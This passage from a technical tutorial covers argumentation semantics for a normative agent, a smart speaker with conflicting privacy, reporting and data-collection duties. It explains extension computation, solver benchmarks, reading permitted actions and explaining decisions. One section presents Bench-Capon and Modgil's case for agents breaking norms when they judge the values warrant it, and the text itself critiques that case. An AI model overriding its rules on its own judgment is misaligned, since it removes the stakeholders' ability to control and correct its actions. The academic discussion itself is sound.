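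The experiments are more relevant to whether an agent represents its stakeholders correctly. Stakeholders who write norms have some idea of what should happen when the norms conflict. If they expect a deadlock to leave both options open, a program that uses grounded semantics will misapply their norms even though it has copied them exactly. An engineer can check for this mismatch by showing stakeholders a few small conflicts between their own norms and asking which combinations of duties they would accept.

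Human judgements also matter for explanations. For example, the smart home's explanation for calling the police depends on reinstatement. Users who still doubt an argument after the objection to it has been answered may find this explanation less convincing than one would expect from the graph.

### Matching the semantics to the task

Alcaraz points out that an algorithm can compute the grounded extension in polynomial time. But he warns that grounded semantics may lead to undesired behaviour in graphs with mutual attacks, self-attacks or other cycles, and recommends a semantics such as preferred for those. This advice works well for mutual attacks, where the preferred extensions represent the agent's options. It is less helpful for self-attacks and odd cycles, because preferred semantics can leave the same arguments undecided as grounded semantics does.

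| Situation | Suitable semantics | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The graph has no cycles. | Grounded | All the semantics agree, and this one is the quickest to compute. |
| The agent needs one quick answer, and it is safe to have no obligations. | Grounded | There is always exactly one extension, but undecided obligations need a separate check. |
| The agent needs one cautious answer, and grounded semantics accepts too little. | Ideal | It accepts at least as much and still gives one extension. |
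| Duties conflict with each other, and someone or something can choose between them later. | Preferred | Each extension is one defensible combination of duties. |
| Every argument needs a verdict, and the graph has no odd cycles. | Stable | Nothing stays undecided, and an extension always exists. |
| Odd cycles or self-defeating arguments block a decision that cannot wait. | CF2 | It still offers options, though they may contain arguments with unanswered objections. |
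| The facts are in dispute, and several actions may be equally good. | Prakken's combination of grounded and preferred | The agent may choose freely between actions, but not between beliefs. |

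## Computing the extension

The speaker's graph is small enough to solve by hand, but a real device may have thousands of arguments. A program's running time depends on the semantics and the exact question, often more than on the size of the graph.

### Marking arguments in and out

The grounded extension needs no search. A program marks every argument without defeaters "in" and whatever those arguments defeat "out". It then ignores the arguments that are out and repeats both steps until nothing changes, which leaves the rest undecided. Alcaraz gives an example with four arguments, in which b defeats a, c defeats b, and d defeats both a and c:

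| Pass | Newly in | Newly out |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | d | a, c |
| 2 | b | none |
| 3 | none | none |

Nothing defeats d, so it is in, which puts a and c out. Since c was the only defeater of b, b is in too, and the grounded extension is {b, d}.

Mathematicians describe the same calculation with a function Γ, which takes a set of arguments and returns every argument that the set defends. Han, Xiong and Ma (2026), in *Incorporating argumentation frameworks for LLM decision-making*, define the grounded extension as the *least fixed point* of Γ, the smallest set that Γ returns unchanged. To find it, start from the empty set and apply Γ repeatedly:

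- Γ(∅) = {d}
- Γ({d}) = {b, d}
- Γ({b, d}) = {b, d}

The program can avoid rescanning the whole graph on each pass by keeping a count, for each argument, of the defeaters that are not yet out. It marks an argument in when its count reaches zero. This way, it follows each arrow at most once, so a graph twice as large takes about twice as long.

On the speaker's graph, this method stops after the four facts and A4. Finding the speaker's other extensions takes a search.

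### Stable extensions as equations

In a stable extension, an argument is in exactly when none of its defeaters is in. Let x1 be true if A1 is in the extension and false otherwise, and likewise for the other arguments. The speaker's graph then gives five equations:

- x1 = not x2 and not x5
- x2 = not x1 and not x5
- x3 = not x2
- x4 = true
- x5 = not x2

x2 appears in most of the equations, so we can try both of its values. If x2 is true, then x1, x3 and x5 are false, and the second equation holds. This gives the extension {A2, A4}, plus the facts. If x2 is false, then x3 and x5 are true, which makes x1 false. The second equation holds again, because x5 makes its right side false. This gives {A3, A4, A5}.

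For the three witnesses who call each other unreliable, the equations have no solution, so there is no stable extension.

For larger graphs, engineers use a *SAT solver*, a program that looks for true and false values that satisfy a list of logical conditions. Each condition must be a *clause*, a list of alternatives of which at least one holds. The equation for x2 becomes three clauses:

- not x2, or not x1
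- not x2, or not x5
- x2, or x1, or x5

The solver assigns a value to one variable and derives what follows. If it reaches a contradiction, it adds a clause that excludes the combination of values responsible, then backtracks. These added clauses keep it from repeating the same combination, which matters a great deal when there are thousands of variables.

Adding one clause tests whether a single argument is accepted. With the clause "x3", a solution exists only if some stable extension contains A3, which makes A3 credulously accepted. With "not x3" instead, any solution is a stable extension without A3, so A3 is sceptically accepted if there is no solution. For the speaker, both versions have a solution, so A3 is credulously but not sceptically accepted.

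If the graph has no stable extension, every argument passes the second test, because there is no extension that could leave it out. *ICCMA 2023*, by Järvisalo, Lehtonen and Niskanen, reports that at least 101 of 329 test graphs in the fifth International Competition on Computational Models of Argumentation (ICCMA) had no stable extension. An agent that uses stable semantics should therefore check that an extension exists before it checks whether an argument is in all of them.

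*Answer-set programming* is an alternative to writing clauses. The engineer writes general rules and supplies the graph as a list of arguments and defeats, and the solver applies the rules to every argument. Two rules are enough for stable semantics: an argument is "in" if it is not "out", and it is "out" if an argument that is "in" defeats it.

### Searching for the largest sets

Preferred extensions can leave arguments undecided, so each argument needs two variables, one for "in" and one for "out". If both are false, the argument is undecided. The solutions are then the complete extensions, and the program has to find the largest ones:

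1. Find any complete extension.
2. Ask for a complete extension that contains all of it and at least one more argument.
3. Repeat step 2 until there is no solution. The last set found is a preferred extension.
4. To find another, start again, but require at least one argument from outside each preferred extension found so far.

For the speaker, the solver might start with just the facts and A4. When asked for a larger complete extension, it adds A2, and the resulting set cannot be enlarged further. The program then requires at least one argument outside that set (A1, A3 or A5), and the solver returns {A3, A4, A5}, which cannot be enlarged either. The search ends there because every complete extension is contained in one of these two sets.

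Listing every preferred extension can be impractical. Twenty separate conflicts, each between two obligations that defeat each other, produce 2^20 = 1,048,576 preferred extensions. The Jiminy can recognise a dilemma without this list by checking which obligations occur in at least one preferred extension and whether any two of them conflict. Finding these obligations takes one check per obligation, so forty in this example and four for the speaker. In the speaker's case, A1 occurs in no preferred extension, A2, A3 and A5 each occur in one, and A2 conflicts with both A3 and A5.

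### How hard each question is

Järvisalo and colleagues list the computational complexity of these questions, which describes how the work grows with the size of the graph in the worst case:

| Semantics | Is the argument in at least one extension? | Is it in every extension? |
|---|---|---|
| Grounded | P | P |
| Complete | NP-complete | P |
| Stable | NP-complete | coNP-complete |
| Preferred | NP-complete | Π₂ᵖ-complete |
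| Ideal | Θ₂ᵖ-complete | Θ₂ᵖ-complete |

**P** means that the time grows no faster than some fixed power of the graph's size, so these questions are rarely a problem.

For an **NP-complete** question, an extension that contains the argument is evidence for a "yes" and is quick to check. Every known method for finding such an extension can take exponential time on some graphs. For a **coNP-complete** question, an extension without the argument is quickly checked evidence for a "no".

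**Π₂ᵖ-complete** questions are a level harder because even the evidence is hard to check. Showing that some preferred extension lacks an argument requires showing that the proposed set is preferred, which means ruling out every larger admissible set. **Θ₂ᵖ-complete** questions lie in between, and a program can answer them with a small number of calls to a solver for NP questions.

The table shows that the wording of a question affects how hard it is to answer. Checking whether an argument is in at least one preferred extension is no harder than checking whether it is in at least one complete extension, because every complete extension is part of some preferred extension. The Jiminy's test for a dilemma requires only this easier check, whereas finding the duties that belong to every preferred extension is the hardest problem in the table.

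### How solvers perform

The latest ICCMA took place in 2025, and Wallner announced the final results in February 2026 (*ICCMA 2025*). The main track used 322 graphs with at least 100 arguments each (Apostolakis, Popescu and Wallner, *Sixth International Competition on Computational Models of Argumentation*). Solvers had 1,200 seconds of processor time and 32 GB of memory for each question.

ICCMA's *Results and Data* ranks the solvers by average time and counts each failure as 2,400 seconds, so a solver's average puts an upper limit on its number of failures. For example, a solver that averaged 88 seconds over 322 graphs failed on at most 11 of them.

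| Question | Best solver | Average score | Graphs solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is it in some complete (or preferred) extension? | µ-toksia | 88 s | at least 311 (97%) |
| Is it in some stable extension? | Fudge | 73 s | at least 313 (97%) |
| Is it in every stable extension? | Fudge | 103 s | at least 309 (96%) |
| Is it in every preferred extension? | µ-toksia | 127 s | at least 305 (95%) |
| Find one preferred extension. | Fudge | 98 s | at least 309 (96%) |
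| Find the ideal extension. | Fudge | 200 s | at least 296 (92%) |

Most of these graphs come from collections that earlier competitions also used. In 2023 the graphs had between 100 and 2.5 million arguments, averaging about 29,800.

A graph's size alone is a poor guide to how hard it is to solve. In 2023, one family included graphs with up to 89,425 arguments, and at least one solver handled every graph in it for each question about complete, preferred, stable and ideal semantics. Under two other semantics, which are harder to compute, no solver could handle some graphs with only 301 to 1,489 arguments.

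It is hard to say how well these results carry over to a graph of norms. Many of the test graphs are random or built to be difficult, and Järvisalo and colleagues ask for more examples from real uses. The little evidence from realistic cases is encouraging. The 2025 organisers added a set of rule-based problems modelled on a real application, and these were computationally simple. The competition does not cover CF2 or Prakken's combination of grounded and preferred semantics, so an engineer who chooses either has to measure its speed separately.

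Most of the exact solvers build on SAT or answer-set solvers. *AFCA* (2026) describes one that instead enumerates certain sets of arguments directly. That solver averaged 196 seconds on the first question in the table, more than twice the winner's score.

Trying a solver takes little preparation. In the competition's file format, the first line gives the number of arguments, and each further line gives one arrow. The speaker's graph without its facts is seven lines long:

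```
p af 5
1 2
2 1
2 3
2 5
5 1
5 2
```

Solvers also contain bugs. Before the 2023 competition, Järvisalo and colleagues ran the entries on small random graphs and found wrong extensions from one solver in the main track, and wrong results and crashes from two in the track for changing graphs. The developers fixed these bugs. To guard against such errors, an agent can quickly check that each set it receives has no internal conflicts and defends all its members, but checking that the set is preferred is slow.

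### Skipping the graph

Everything so far assumes that the graph already exists, but a chain of forty rules produced more than two million nodes. Some solvers avoid building the graph by working directly on the rules. Järvisalo and colleagues note that the complexity classes for assumption-based argumentation are the same as for graphs. For assumption-based argumentation, however, the work is measured against the size of the rule set, so a program that first builds an exponentially larger graph makes the problem harder than necessary.

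Lehtonen, Wallner and Järvisalo's ASPforABA uses answer-set programming to compute extensions. It chooses a set of assumptions, derives every statement that follows from them, and checks which other assumptions those statements attack. It doesn't list the separate ways to derive a statement, because one derivation is enough for an attack. On the chain of forty rules, it would derive each of the twenty statements once.

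In the assumption-based form of the speaker's norms, for example, the assumptions are statements such as "the reporting norm applies here". Suppose the solver chooses the norms about reporting the threat, collecting data without permission and registration in Norway. Together with the facts, they yield d3, a2 and i1. a2 counts against both complying with the law and protecting privacy, so the set attacks the two assumptions left out. None of the three conclusions counts against any of the chosen norms. The set is therefore a stable extension, and the solver finds it without building any arguments.

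The 2023 competition used 400 random rule sets, each with between 25 and 5,000 statements, to compare this approach with translation to a graph. The task was to decide whether some complete extension supports a given statement. ASPforABA solved 381 of the problems, while AcbAr, which translates the rules into a compact graph and passes it to µ-toksia, solved 221. ASPforABA solved every problem with up to 500 statements, and those it did not solve were mainly ones with 5,000.

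The advantage of a direct method depends on the shape of the rules. Crustabri, another solver that builds a graph, solved 99 of the 100 problems with at most five rules per conclusion and up to ten conditions per rule, but only 11 of the 100 with up to ten rules per conclusion and at most five conditions per rule. The organisers disqualified it from this track because some of its other answers were wrong. ASPforABA solved all 200 problems. A direct method is therefore most worth considering when stakeholders have given many alternative grounds for the same conclusion.

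ASPforABA also came first on every question in 2025, when 120 of the 320 problems were designed to be hard. It averaged 294 seconds on the same question, which means it solved at least 281 of the 320. AcbAr averaged 819 seconds.

The same three researchers wrote ASPforASPIC, which applies the idea to ASPIC+ by choosing among uncertain premises and defeasible rules. Baldi and colleagues adapted the ASPforABA encoding to handle conflicts between ethical principles. Their program supports stable but not preferred semantics, so an odd cycle can leave it with no answer unless the user allows it to discard some attacks.

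#### Rules about any person or device

These solvers still need a separate copy of each general norm for every combination of people and devices. The ANGRY prototype by Diller and colleagues finds the copies that matter by translating the rules into Datalog, a database query language. It first computes which statements the rules could yield if all attacks are ignored, then makes only the copies whose conditions are among those statements. For example, the norm "if X threatens Y in a recording made by device Z, Z should report X" needs two copies if the facts include one device, one person who made threats and two people threatened. The other copies can safely be left out because a rule whose condition cannot be derived never produces an argument.

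Answer-set systems already have tools for this job, but they often simplify the rules in ways that suit only stable semantics. ANGRY's simplifications are designed for ASPIC+. Diller and colleagues tested ANGRY in three scenarios and found that it scales. In one comparison, they used it with the solver ASPforASPIC against Arg2P, the only earlier system for ASPIC+-style rules with variables. Other researchers had found Arg2P impractical on large problems.

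### Deciding in under a second

A twenty-minute limit suits a competition better than a device in someone's home. The surest way to meet a shorter deadline is to compute the extensions before the device ships and store them. An engineer can do this for the speaker because three of its four facts never change, which leaves only two contexts, one with a threat and one without. Computing both would also expose a problem in the model. Without a threat, A3 and A5 disappear, but A1 and A2 still defeat each other, so the speaker faces a dilemma even when it has recorded nothing dangerous. Computing every context in advance is still manageable with ten true-or-false facts, which give 1,024 contexts, but thirty facts give more than a billion.

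If there are too many contexts to prepare, the agent should shrink the problem before it starts a search, first by running the grounded method. Any argument this method marks in belongs to every complete, preferred and stable extension, and an argument it marks out belongs to none of them, so the agent only has to search the undecided arguments.

The second cut removes irrelevant arguments. Under grounded and preferred semantics, only arguments with a path of arrows to A3 can affect whether A3 is accepted. Following the arrows backwards from A3 leads to A2, and from there to A1 and A5. If the same device also controlled the heating, its hundreds of heating norms wouldn't matter unless an arrow connected them to this group. This shortcut isn't safe for stable semantics, because an odd cycle among the heating norms could leave the whole graph with no stable extension.

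#### After a change

When a fact or norm changes, the agent can follow the arrows forwards from the arguments that were added, removed or newly defeated, because under grounded and preferred semantics only those arguments and the ones reached from them can change status. For example, a new objection to A3 affects only A3, which defeats nothing, while a new objection to A2 may also affect A1, A3 and A5.

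The 2023 results were mixed on whether reusing earlier work helps. Each test had 64 rounds, each with 16 questions about a graph followed by 32 changes to it, for a total of 1,024 questions in 1,200 seconds. Crustabri, which kept its SAT solver running and switched parts of the problem on and off, came first on all three types of question. Of the two versions of µ-toksia, however, the one that rebuilt the problem from scratch each time did better on all three types than the one that worked similarly to Crustabri. These results are a reason to measure both approaches before choosing the more complicated one.

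These tests are also the best evidence on short deadlines. Crustabri's score on the question about complete extensions implies that it finished at least 259 of the 329 tests. In the tests it finished, it averaged less than 1.2 seconds per question, although single questions may have taken much longer.

#### When time runs out

If a solver times out before finding an extension that contains a duty, the agent must not conclude that no such extension exists. Interrupting a search for preferred extensions also carries a less obvious risk. If the speaker stops after finding {A2, A4}, it has a consistent set that defends itself but has missed another extension that requires it to report the threat. The program should label such a result as incomplete.

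One fallback is to use the grounded extension, which takes little time to compute. A solver called harper++ did this in the 2023 competition's separate track for fast, approximate solvers. To decide whether an argument was in every preferred extension, it returned "yes" only if the argument was in the grounded extension. Its "yes" is always correct, and it was right on 300 of the 303 graphs with a known answer. That score somewhat overstates how well the method works, because the correct answer was "no" on 271 of those graphs.

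For credulous questions, the grounded extension is a much worse substitute. The solver harper++ accepted every argument that the grounded extension did not defeat, and so wrongly accepted 94 of the 161 arguments that belong to no complete extension. Another entrant, fargo-limited, searched to a limited depth for an admissible set containing the argument. It accepted 129 of the 153 acceptable arguments and none wrongly. An agent short of time should prefer this method, because it finds a set of arguments that defends each duty it accepts.

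If some obligations are still undecided at the deadline, the agent needs a default action that its stakeholders agreed on beforehand. The speaker might keep the recording, send nothing and continue the search. That is reasonable for a few seconds, but if many people could die, the stakeholders should also set a time after which the speaker alerts a person.

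## Reading the permitted actions from an extension

For the speaker, a solver returns {A3, A4, A5} and {A2, A4}, each with the four facts. These are sets of arguments, but the speaker's planner works with actions, such as sending a file or switching off the microphone. Liao and colleagues list the obligations in each set and propose using the Jiminy as a "governor" that blocks any planned action it does not recommend. They give no rule for deciding whether an action fits a set of obligations, so an engineer has to supply one.

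### From obligations to options

A workable rule has four steps:

1. Collect the conclusions of all accepted arguments that end in an obligation. {A3, A4, A5} gives d3 (report the threat) and a2 (collect data without permission). A4 ends in an institutional fact, so it adds nothing.
2. Describe each option by what it would make true, using the same statements as the norms. Sending the recording to the police reports the threat but also leaves privacy unprotected, so its effects are d3 and ¬d2.
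3. Reject any option whose effects conflict with one of the obligations.
4. Reject any option that fails to do what the obligations require now.

Let Obl(E) be the obligations in extension E, Due(E) those that the agent must fulfil now, and Eff(o) the effects of option o. Then E permits o if

Eff(o) ∪ Obl(E) is consistent, and Due(E) ⊆ Eff(o).

The combined set is consistent if no statement in it counts against another. The direction of a contrary determines which argument attacks which, but it does not affect consistency, because the speaker cannot both protect privacy and report the threat in either case.

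The fourth step needs information that the speaker's norms lack, because none of them has a deadline. The duty of privacy applies at every moment. The duty to report ends once the speaker has reported, and the stakeholders have to say how soon that must be. The table assumes that every accepted duty is due at once:

| Option | Effects | {A3, A4, A5}: report and collect | {A2, A4}: protect privacy | Grounded extension: no obligations |
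|---|---|---|---|---|
| Send the recording to the police and keep recording without asking | d3, a2, ¬d2 | permitted | breaches d2 | permitted |
| Send the recording to the police and stop recording | d3, ¬a2, ¬d2 | breaches a2 | breaches d2 | permitted |
| Lock the recording, stop recording and tell nobody | d2, ¬d3, ¬a2 | breaches d3 and a2 | permitted | permitted |
| Keep recording without asking and tell nobody | a2, ¬d2, ¬d3 | breaches d3 | breaches d2 | permitted |

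Neither preferred extension permits the second option, though many people would probably choose it if they wanted the speaker to report the threat. Any preferred extension that contains the duty to report also contains the maker's duty to collect data.

The effects do not include whether an option complies with the law. That is a legal judgement, and the table of contraries lists legal compliance as incompatible with protecting privacy. If an engineer added d1 to the effects of locking the recording, {A2, A4} would permit no actions.

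### Stricter and more lenient rules

An engineer could drop the fourth step and reject only options that conflict with a duty. The speaker could then wait an hour before reporting, because waiting does not rule out a later report.

A stricter rule would permit an option only if accepted arguments support all its effects. This rule would leave the speaker with no permitted option, because no argument in {A3, A4, A5} supports leaving privacy unprotected, and none in {A2, A4} supports keeping quiet about the threat.

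*A logic for default deontic reasoning* (2025) discusses *dynamic permission*, which makes the strict rule more usable. An act is dynamically permitted if prohibiting it would stop someone from using an explicit permission. For example, permission to express oneself freely would cover printing a cartoon. If we assume that a duty to report includes permission to report, that permission would also cover the resulting loss of privacy.

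The choice of rule matters most for acts that no norm mentions, such as warning the household. A governor that blocks everything it does not recommend would prevent the warning, while one that blocks an act only when it finds a conflict would allow it. The strict rule is appropriate when an act cannot be undone, but the lenient rule is enough for harmless acts.

### How a dilemma can look like a licence

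The grounded extension contains no obligations, so no option can conflict with one. The rule therefore permits all four options, including the two that neither preferred extension permits. The speaker has only weak permission for these options, not strong permission, because no accepted argument allows any of them.

A situation to which no norm applies would give the same result. The agent's log would list no prohibited actions in either case, even though the speaker faces a serious conflict of duties in one of them. Liao and colleagues suggest that if dilemmas remain at the end, or the only extension is empty, the Jiminy could let the agent choose any action. That may be reasonable for an agent that can reason about ethics by itself, which the speaker cannot do.

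A safer rule also uses the labels in, out and undecided. For each option, the agent lists the obligation arguments that the option would breach:

- If at least one of them is in, the option is forbidden.
- If all of them are out, or there are none, the option is weakly permitted.
- If none is in but at least one is undecided, the option is unresolved.

Under grounded semantics, all four of the speaker's options are then unresolved, and the agent knows that it still has a conflict to settle.

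### Why acts from different extensions do not mix

With preferred semantics, the agent should test whole options against one extension at a time. Checking each act separately, and allowing it if some extension does, would wrongly permit the second option in the table. In that option the speaker sends the recording, which {A3, A4, A5} allows, and stops recording, which {A2, A4} allows, but neither extension permits both acts.

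Liao and colleagues combine duties from different extensions into one recommendation when none of the duties conflict. The reasons for those duties may still be incompatible. Suppose a recording is evidence in one extension, so the speaker must keep it, but in another it is a private conversation and not evidence, so the speaker must encrypt it. The recommendation is to keep and encrypt the recording, although no extension supports both. This is harmless here, but it could be burdensome if each duty required a lot of work or restricted someone's freedom.

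### Permissions as exceptions

Liao and colleagues also give a variant of the speaker example in which a permissive norm replaces the law's GDPR norm. The new norm permits a company that does business legally in Norway to leave its users' privacy unprotected. Once the stakeholders pool their norms, A4 supplies the condition for this permission. Permissions outrank obligations, so the new argument defeats A2.

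The only preferred extension reported contains duties to comply with the law and to report the threat. If the law allows it, the speaker may now send the recording to the police and stop recording.

This result depends on Liao and colleagues also having the permission defeat A5, the argument for collecting data without permission. That step is questionable because a device can leave privacy unprotected and collect data at the same time, and the table of contraries lists no conflict between the two. Without that defeat, A5 survives and defeats A1, so the speaker must report the threat and keep collecting data.

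A permission removes a duty but does not require the agent to do anything. Liao and colleagues prove that any single accepted permission is compatible with all the accepted obligations. They do not prove this for several permissions together, and it is not true in general. The speaker may have permission to delete a recording and permission to give it to a lawyer, but it cannot give the lawyer a recording it has already deleted. An agent should therefore check the combined effects of the permissions it plans to use.

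### Governatori's result on weak permission

So far, we have read weak permissions from the extension after computing it. *Weak Permission is not Well-Founded, Grounded and Stable* (Governatori, 2024) considers systems that must derive weak permissions themselves because other norms depend on them.

Governatori takes his example from a real dispute in 2019, when the Italian government banned the Sea Watch 3, an NGO ship, from rescuing migrants in a zone off the Italian coast. Maritime law requires ships to assist nearby vessels in distress. Governatori adds that ships with permission not to assist must alert the authorities and keep clear of the area. Suppose the Sea Watch 3 alerts the authorities but stays to help. It has broken the rule about keeping clear if the conflict between the ban and the duty to assist creates a weak permission not to assist, but not otherwise. An Italian tribunal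 later ruled that maritime law prevailed in this case.

To see what the standard semantics imply, Governatori uses two norms without conditions, one that makes *a* obligatory and one that forbids it. He gives every statement a default argument that it is weakly permitted, which any argument for the opposite obligation attacks. He also assumes that whatever is obligatory is permitted. This gives six arguments, labelled G1 to G6 here:

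| Argument | Conclusion | Attackers |
|---|---|---|
| G1 | *a* is weakly permitted | G4 |
| G2 | not-*a* is weakly permitted | G3 |
| G3 | *a* is obligatory | G4, G6 |
| G4 | not-*a* is obligatory | G3, G5 |
| G5 | *a* is permitted, because it is obligatory | G4, G6 |
| G6 | not-*a* is permitted, because it is obligatory | G3, G5 |

Every argument has an attacker, so the grounded extension is empty and contains neither the obligations nor the weak permissions. There are two stable extensions, {G1, G3, G5} and {G2, G4, G6}. Each weak permission appears in only one of them, so neither is sceptically accepted. Governatori proves that this happens whenever two applicable norms impose opposite obligations, since his system has no priorities to settle the conflict.

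The result depends on what counts as the absence of a prohibition. When we read weak permission from the finished extension, an action is permitted if the extension does not contain a prohibition of it. But G1 is accepted as an argument only if its attacker G4 is out, and grounded semantics leaves G4 undecided. The two definitions therefore disagree exactly when there is a dilemma.

#### A semantics that accepts both permissions

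Governatori and Rotolo (2025), in *Deontic Argumentation*, keep these arguments but change the semantics. Their method builds a list of accepted arguments and a list of rejected ones in rounds. It rejects an obligation if it has accepted all of an attacker's own sub-arguments, even if it rejects that attacker too. In the first round, it rejects both G3 and G4 because they attack each other. In the second, G1 and G2 have no attackers left, so the method accepts both weak permissions. It always gives exactly one result, which never contains two arguments that attack each other.

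The idea comes from defeasible logic, an older rule-based system. *Computing Strong and Weak Permissions in Defeasible Logic* (2012) defines an act as weakly permitted if one can prove in the logic that the attempt to derive the opposite obligation fails.

Governatori and Rotolo also give a legal argument for accepting both permissions. If both obligations were in force, the law would punish people whatever they did. If a court enforced only one, it would be judging people by a solution they could not have known when they acted. The remaining possibility is that neither obligation is in force, so both acts are weakly permitted.

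This argument is persuasive for conflicts within one legal system, but Governatori and Rotolo do not extend it to conflicts between systems. In their view, conflicting norms from different legal systems both stay in force, and a person cannot comply with both.

The Jiminy's stakeholders seem closer to separate systems. Liao and colleagues compare them to countries under international law, none of which outranks the others. On this view, the conflict between the user's privacy norm and the maker's norm on collecting data does not permit the speaker to ignore either. Only the conflict between privacy and reporting could create weak permissions, because both norms come from the user.

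The argument is also about punishment. It may show that nobody should blame the speaker for choosing either act, but not that the two acts are equally good.

An engineer whose norms have weak permissions as conditions needs a semantics like Governatori and Rotolo's. Liao and colleagues' norms can have only facts as conditions, so checking the labels and reporting unresolved duties is enough for the speaker.

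### Duties the agent has broken or cannot fulfil

Facts outrank obligations, so no extension contains a duty that the speaker has already broken. Because the statement d2 covers privacy in general, a single leak leaves no accepted obligation to protect the remaining recordings, and the rule no longer stops the speaker from sending those to strangers too. The engineer can prevent this by using a separate statement for each recording.

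The stakeholders should also say what the speaker must do after a breach, for example tell the user about the leak. Philosophers call this a *contrary-to-duty obligation*. Liao and colleagues mention the standard example that one should not kill, but anyone who does should kill gently. The norm about leaks fits their system because its condition, that the leak has happened, is a fact.

Sometimes the rule rejects every option. Suppose the accepted arguments are {A3, A4, A5}, but the speaker's internet connection is down. The duties to report and to collect data are compatible, but without a connection the speaker can only collect data. The list of permitted actions may also be empty because the planner left out a suitable option, or because the recommendation contains a conflict that nobody checked for. To save time, Liao and colleagues let the engineer limit the search for dilemmas to certain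 decisions. The recommendation still includes duties about other decisions, so it could contain two incompatible duties about the heating, for example.

If the list of permitted actions is empty, the agent can first compare what the options breach instead of returning to its ordinary program. Without a connection, locking the recording and switching off the microphone breaches both duties, while continuing to record breaches only the duty to report. The second option is better by the standards of this extension, because the first breaches the same duty and one more. If each option breaches a duty that the other doesn't, the agent needs a ranking or a person to decide.

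### Judging whole plans

Checking one act at a time can miss a breach of privacy. Suppose the speaker sends one message that contains a name and another that contains an address. Neither message alone reveals who lives at the address, but the two together do. The agent therefore has to list the combined effects of all the steps in a plan.

It is also a mistake to rule out an action just because it does not fulfil the duty by itself. Recording for one more minute does not report a threat, but it may be a sensible first step if the speaker needs to confirm what it heard. The plan fulfils the duty only if a later step sends the report in time.

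The test also depends on the kind of duty. If a duty applies at every moment, as privacy does, the agent must check the situation after each step. A duty that the agent has to fulfil only once, such as reporting, is met if any step fulfils it before the deadline. New facts may arrive while the agent carries out the plan, so it should also recompute the extension before any step it cannot undo.

### When an agent may break a norm

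The rule treats every accepted obligation as binding. Bench-Capon and Modgil (2017), in *Norms and Value Based Reasoning*, argue that agents should sometimes be able to violate norms. If designers make prohibited actions unavailable, the agent cannot adapt to situations the designers did not foresee. Bench-Capon and Modgil want agents to reason about the values that norms are meant to serve when deciding whether and how best to break one.

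They build on *value-based argumentation frameworks*, in which each argument promotes a value and each "audience" has its own ranking of values. An attack fails if the audience ranks the attacked argument's value above the attacker's. If the speaker ranks public safety above privacy, the attack from A2 on A3 fails, so the duty to report no longer depends on the maker's norm about collecting data.

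Values also help compare different ways of breaking a norm. If the speaker has a duty of privacy but has recorded plans for a bombing, it could send the police its whole archive or only the relevant minute. Both breach d2, so the rule doesn't distinguish them, but the short clip reveals much less about the household.

Bench-Capon and Modgil acknowledge that this requires an acceptable ranking of values, and they do not claim that reasoning about values is enough by itself. In practice, an agent that breaks norms whenever it thinks the stakes are high enough will also break them when it is wrong about the stakes, for example because it has mistaken a television drama for a real conspiracy.

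If the stakeholders can foresee the emergency, a permissive norm is better, because everyone can examine the exception beforehand. Bench-Capon and Modgil's argument is strongest for emergencies that nobody foresaw. In such an emergency, a home speaker could propose the violation to a person instead of acting alone. This compromise fails if nobody can answer in time, so the stakeholders should decide in advance what the speaker does in that case.

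### Explaining a permitted or refused act

Liao and colleagues' explanations rest on an accepted argument's *defenders*, the accepted arguments that defeat its attackers. Suppose the agent has settled on {A3, A4, A5} and sends the recording to the police. Its explanation would be:

- The recording contains signs of a grave danger, and the user's norm says that the speaker should report such dangers (A3).
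- The duty to protect privacy counts against reporting (A2).
- The duty to collect data without permission defeats the duty to protect privacy (A5).

The last step may well alarm the user, but it accurately describes the graph, because A5 is the only accepted argument that defeats A2. The engineer can learn from such an explanation that the norms or the table of contraries need correcting.

To explain a refusal, the agent names the accepted duty that the option would breach. Under the same extension, it refuses the option of sending the recording and then stopping recording, because this would breach the duty in A5. Only A2 defeats A5, and A5 defends itself by defeating A2 in return. In the other extension, A2 defends itself against A5 in the same way. To be honest, the agent must therefore add that another set of duties was equally defensible and explain how it chose between them.

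Weakly permitted acts are harder to explain because there may be no argument to cite. An agent that says nothing forbids an act should also say whether this is because no norm mentions the act, a norm's conditions do not hold, or the argument for a prohibition has been defeated.

Yu and Lu (2024), in *Explaining Non-monotonic Normative Reasoning using Argumentation Theory with Deontic Logic*, propose four elements for explaining the design of autonomous vehicles to regulators and the public:

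1. the main reasoning behind the accepted action
2. the reasons for rejecting the alternatives
3. the legal or ethical principles that justify the action, such as putting life before property
4. a clear statement of what is required, optional or prohibited

The first two come from the speaker's graph and the table that links its nodes to their norms. The third requires the engineer to record which principle each norm serves. Yu and Lu's system does this, but the Jiminy does not.

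The fourth follows from the permitted options. An act is required if every permitted option includes it, prohibited if none does, and optional otherwise. Under {A3, A4, A5}, the speaker has only one permitted option, so both reporting and recording are required. Applying the same method to the grounded extension would classify both acts as optional, so the explanation has to list them as unresolved instead.

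## What to do when several extensions remain

The speaker's graph has two preferred extensions. One requires protecting privacy, and the other requires reporting the threat and collecting data without permission. Liao and colleagues describe three ways to resolve such a dilemma, which the agent tries in order. It first puts all the stakeholders' arguments in one graph. If the dilemma remains, it pools their norms so that a single argument can draw on norms from several stakeholders. It ranks the stakeholders only if that also fails.

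Each stage changes the graph differently. The table leaves out the facts. Its last column shows the number of pairs of conflicting obligations in which each obligation belongs to at least one extension.

| Stage | Change to the graph | Arguments | Defeats | Extensions | Conflicting pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stakeholders kept apart | none | 5 | 1 | 1 per stakeholder | 3 |
| Arguments meet | new arrows | 5 | 6 | 2 | 2 |
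| Norms pooled | new arguments, with their arrows | 6 | 8 | 3 | 5 |
| Stakeholders ranked, law first | arrows removed or turned round | 6 | 6 | 1 | 0 |

### Pooling can add options

Once the agent pools the norms, it can apply the law's GDPR norm to A4, the maker's argument that it does business legally in Norway. This gives a new argument, A6, that the speaker should comply with the GDPR.

Complying with the GDPR and collecting data without permission conflict in both directions, so A6 and A5 defeat each other. This also rescues A1, the argument for complying with the law, which was out in both earlier extensions. A6 now defends it against A5. The pooled graph has three stable extensions, which are also its preferred extensions:

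| Option | Arguments, besides A4 and the facts | What the speaker should do |
|---|---|---|
| Privacy | A2, A6 | protect privacy and comply with the GDPR |
| Recording | A3, A5 | report the threat and collect data without permission |
| Legal | A1, A3, A6 | comply with the law and the GDPR, and report the threat |

Liao and colleagues find the same three sets and conclude that pooling makes matters worse here, because it resolves no dilemma and adds new ones. In their variant with a legal permission to leave privacy unprotected, pooling leaves a single extension. The result depends on the norms, so an engineer can't assume that stakeholders will agree once they share what they know.

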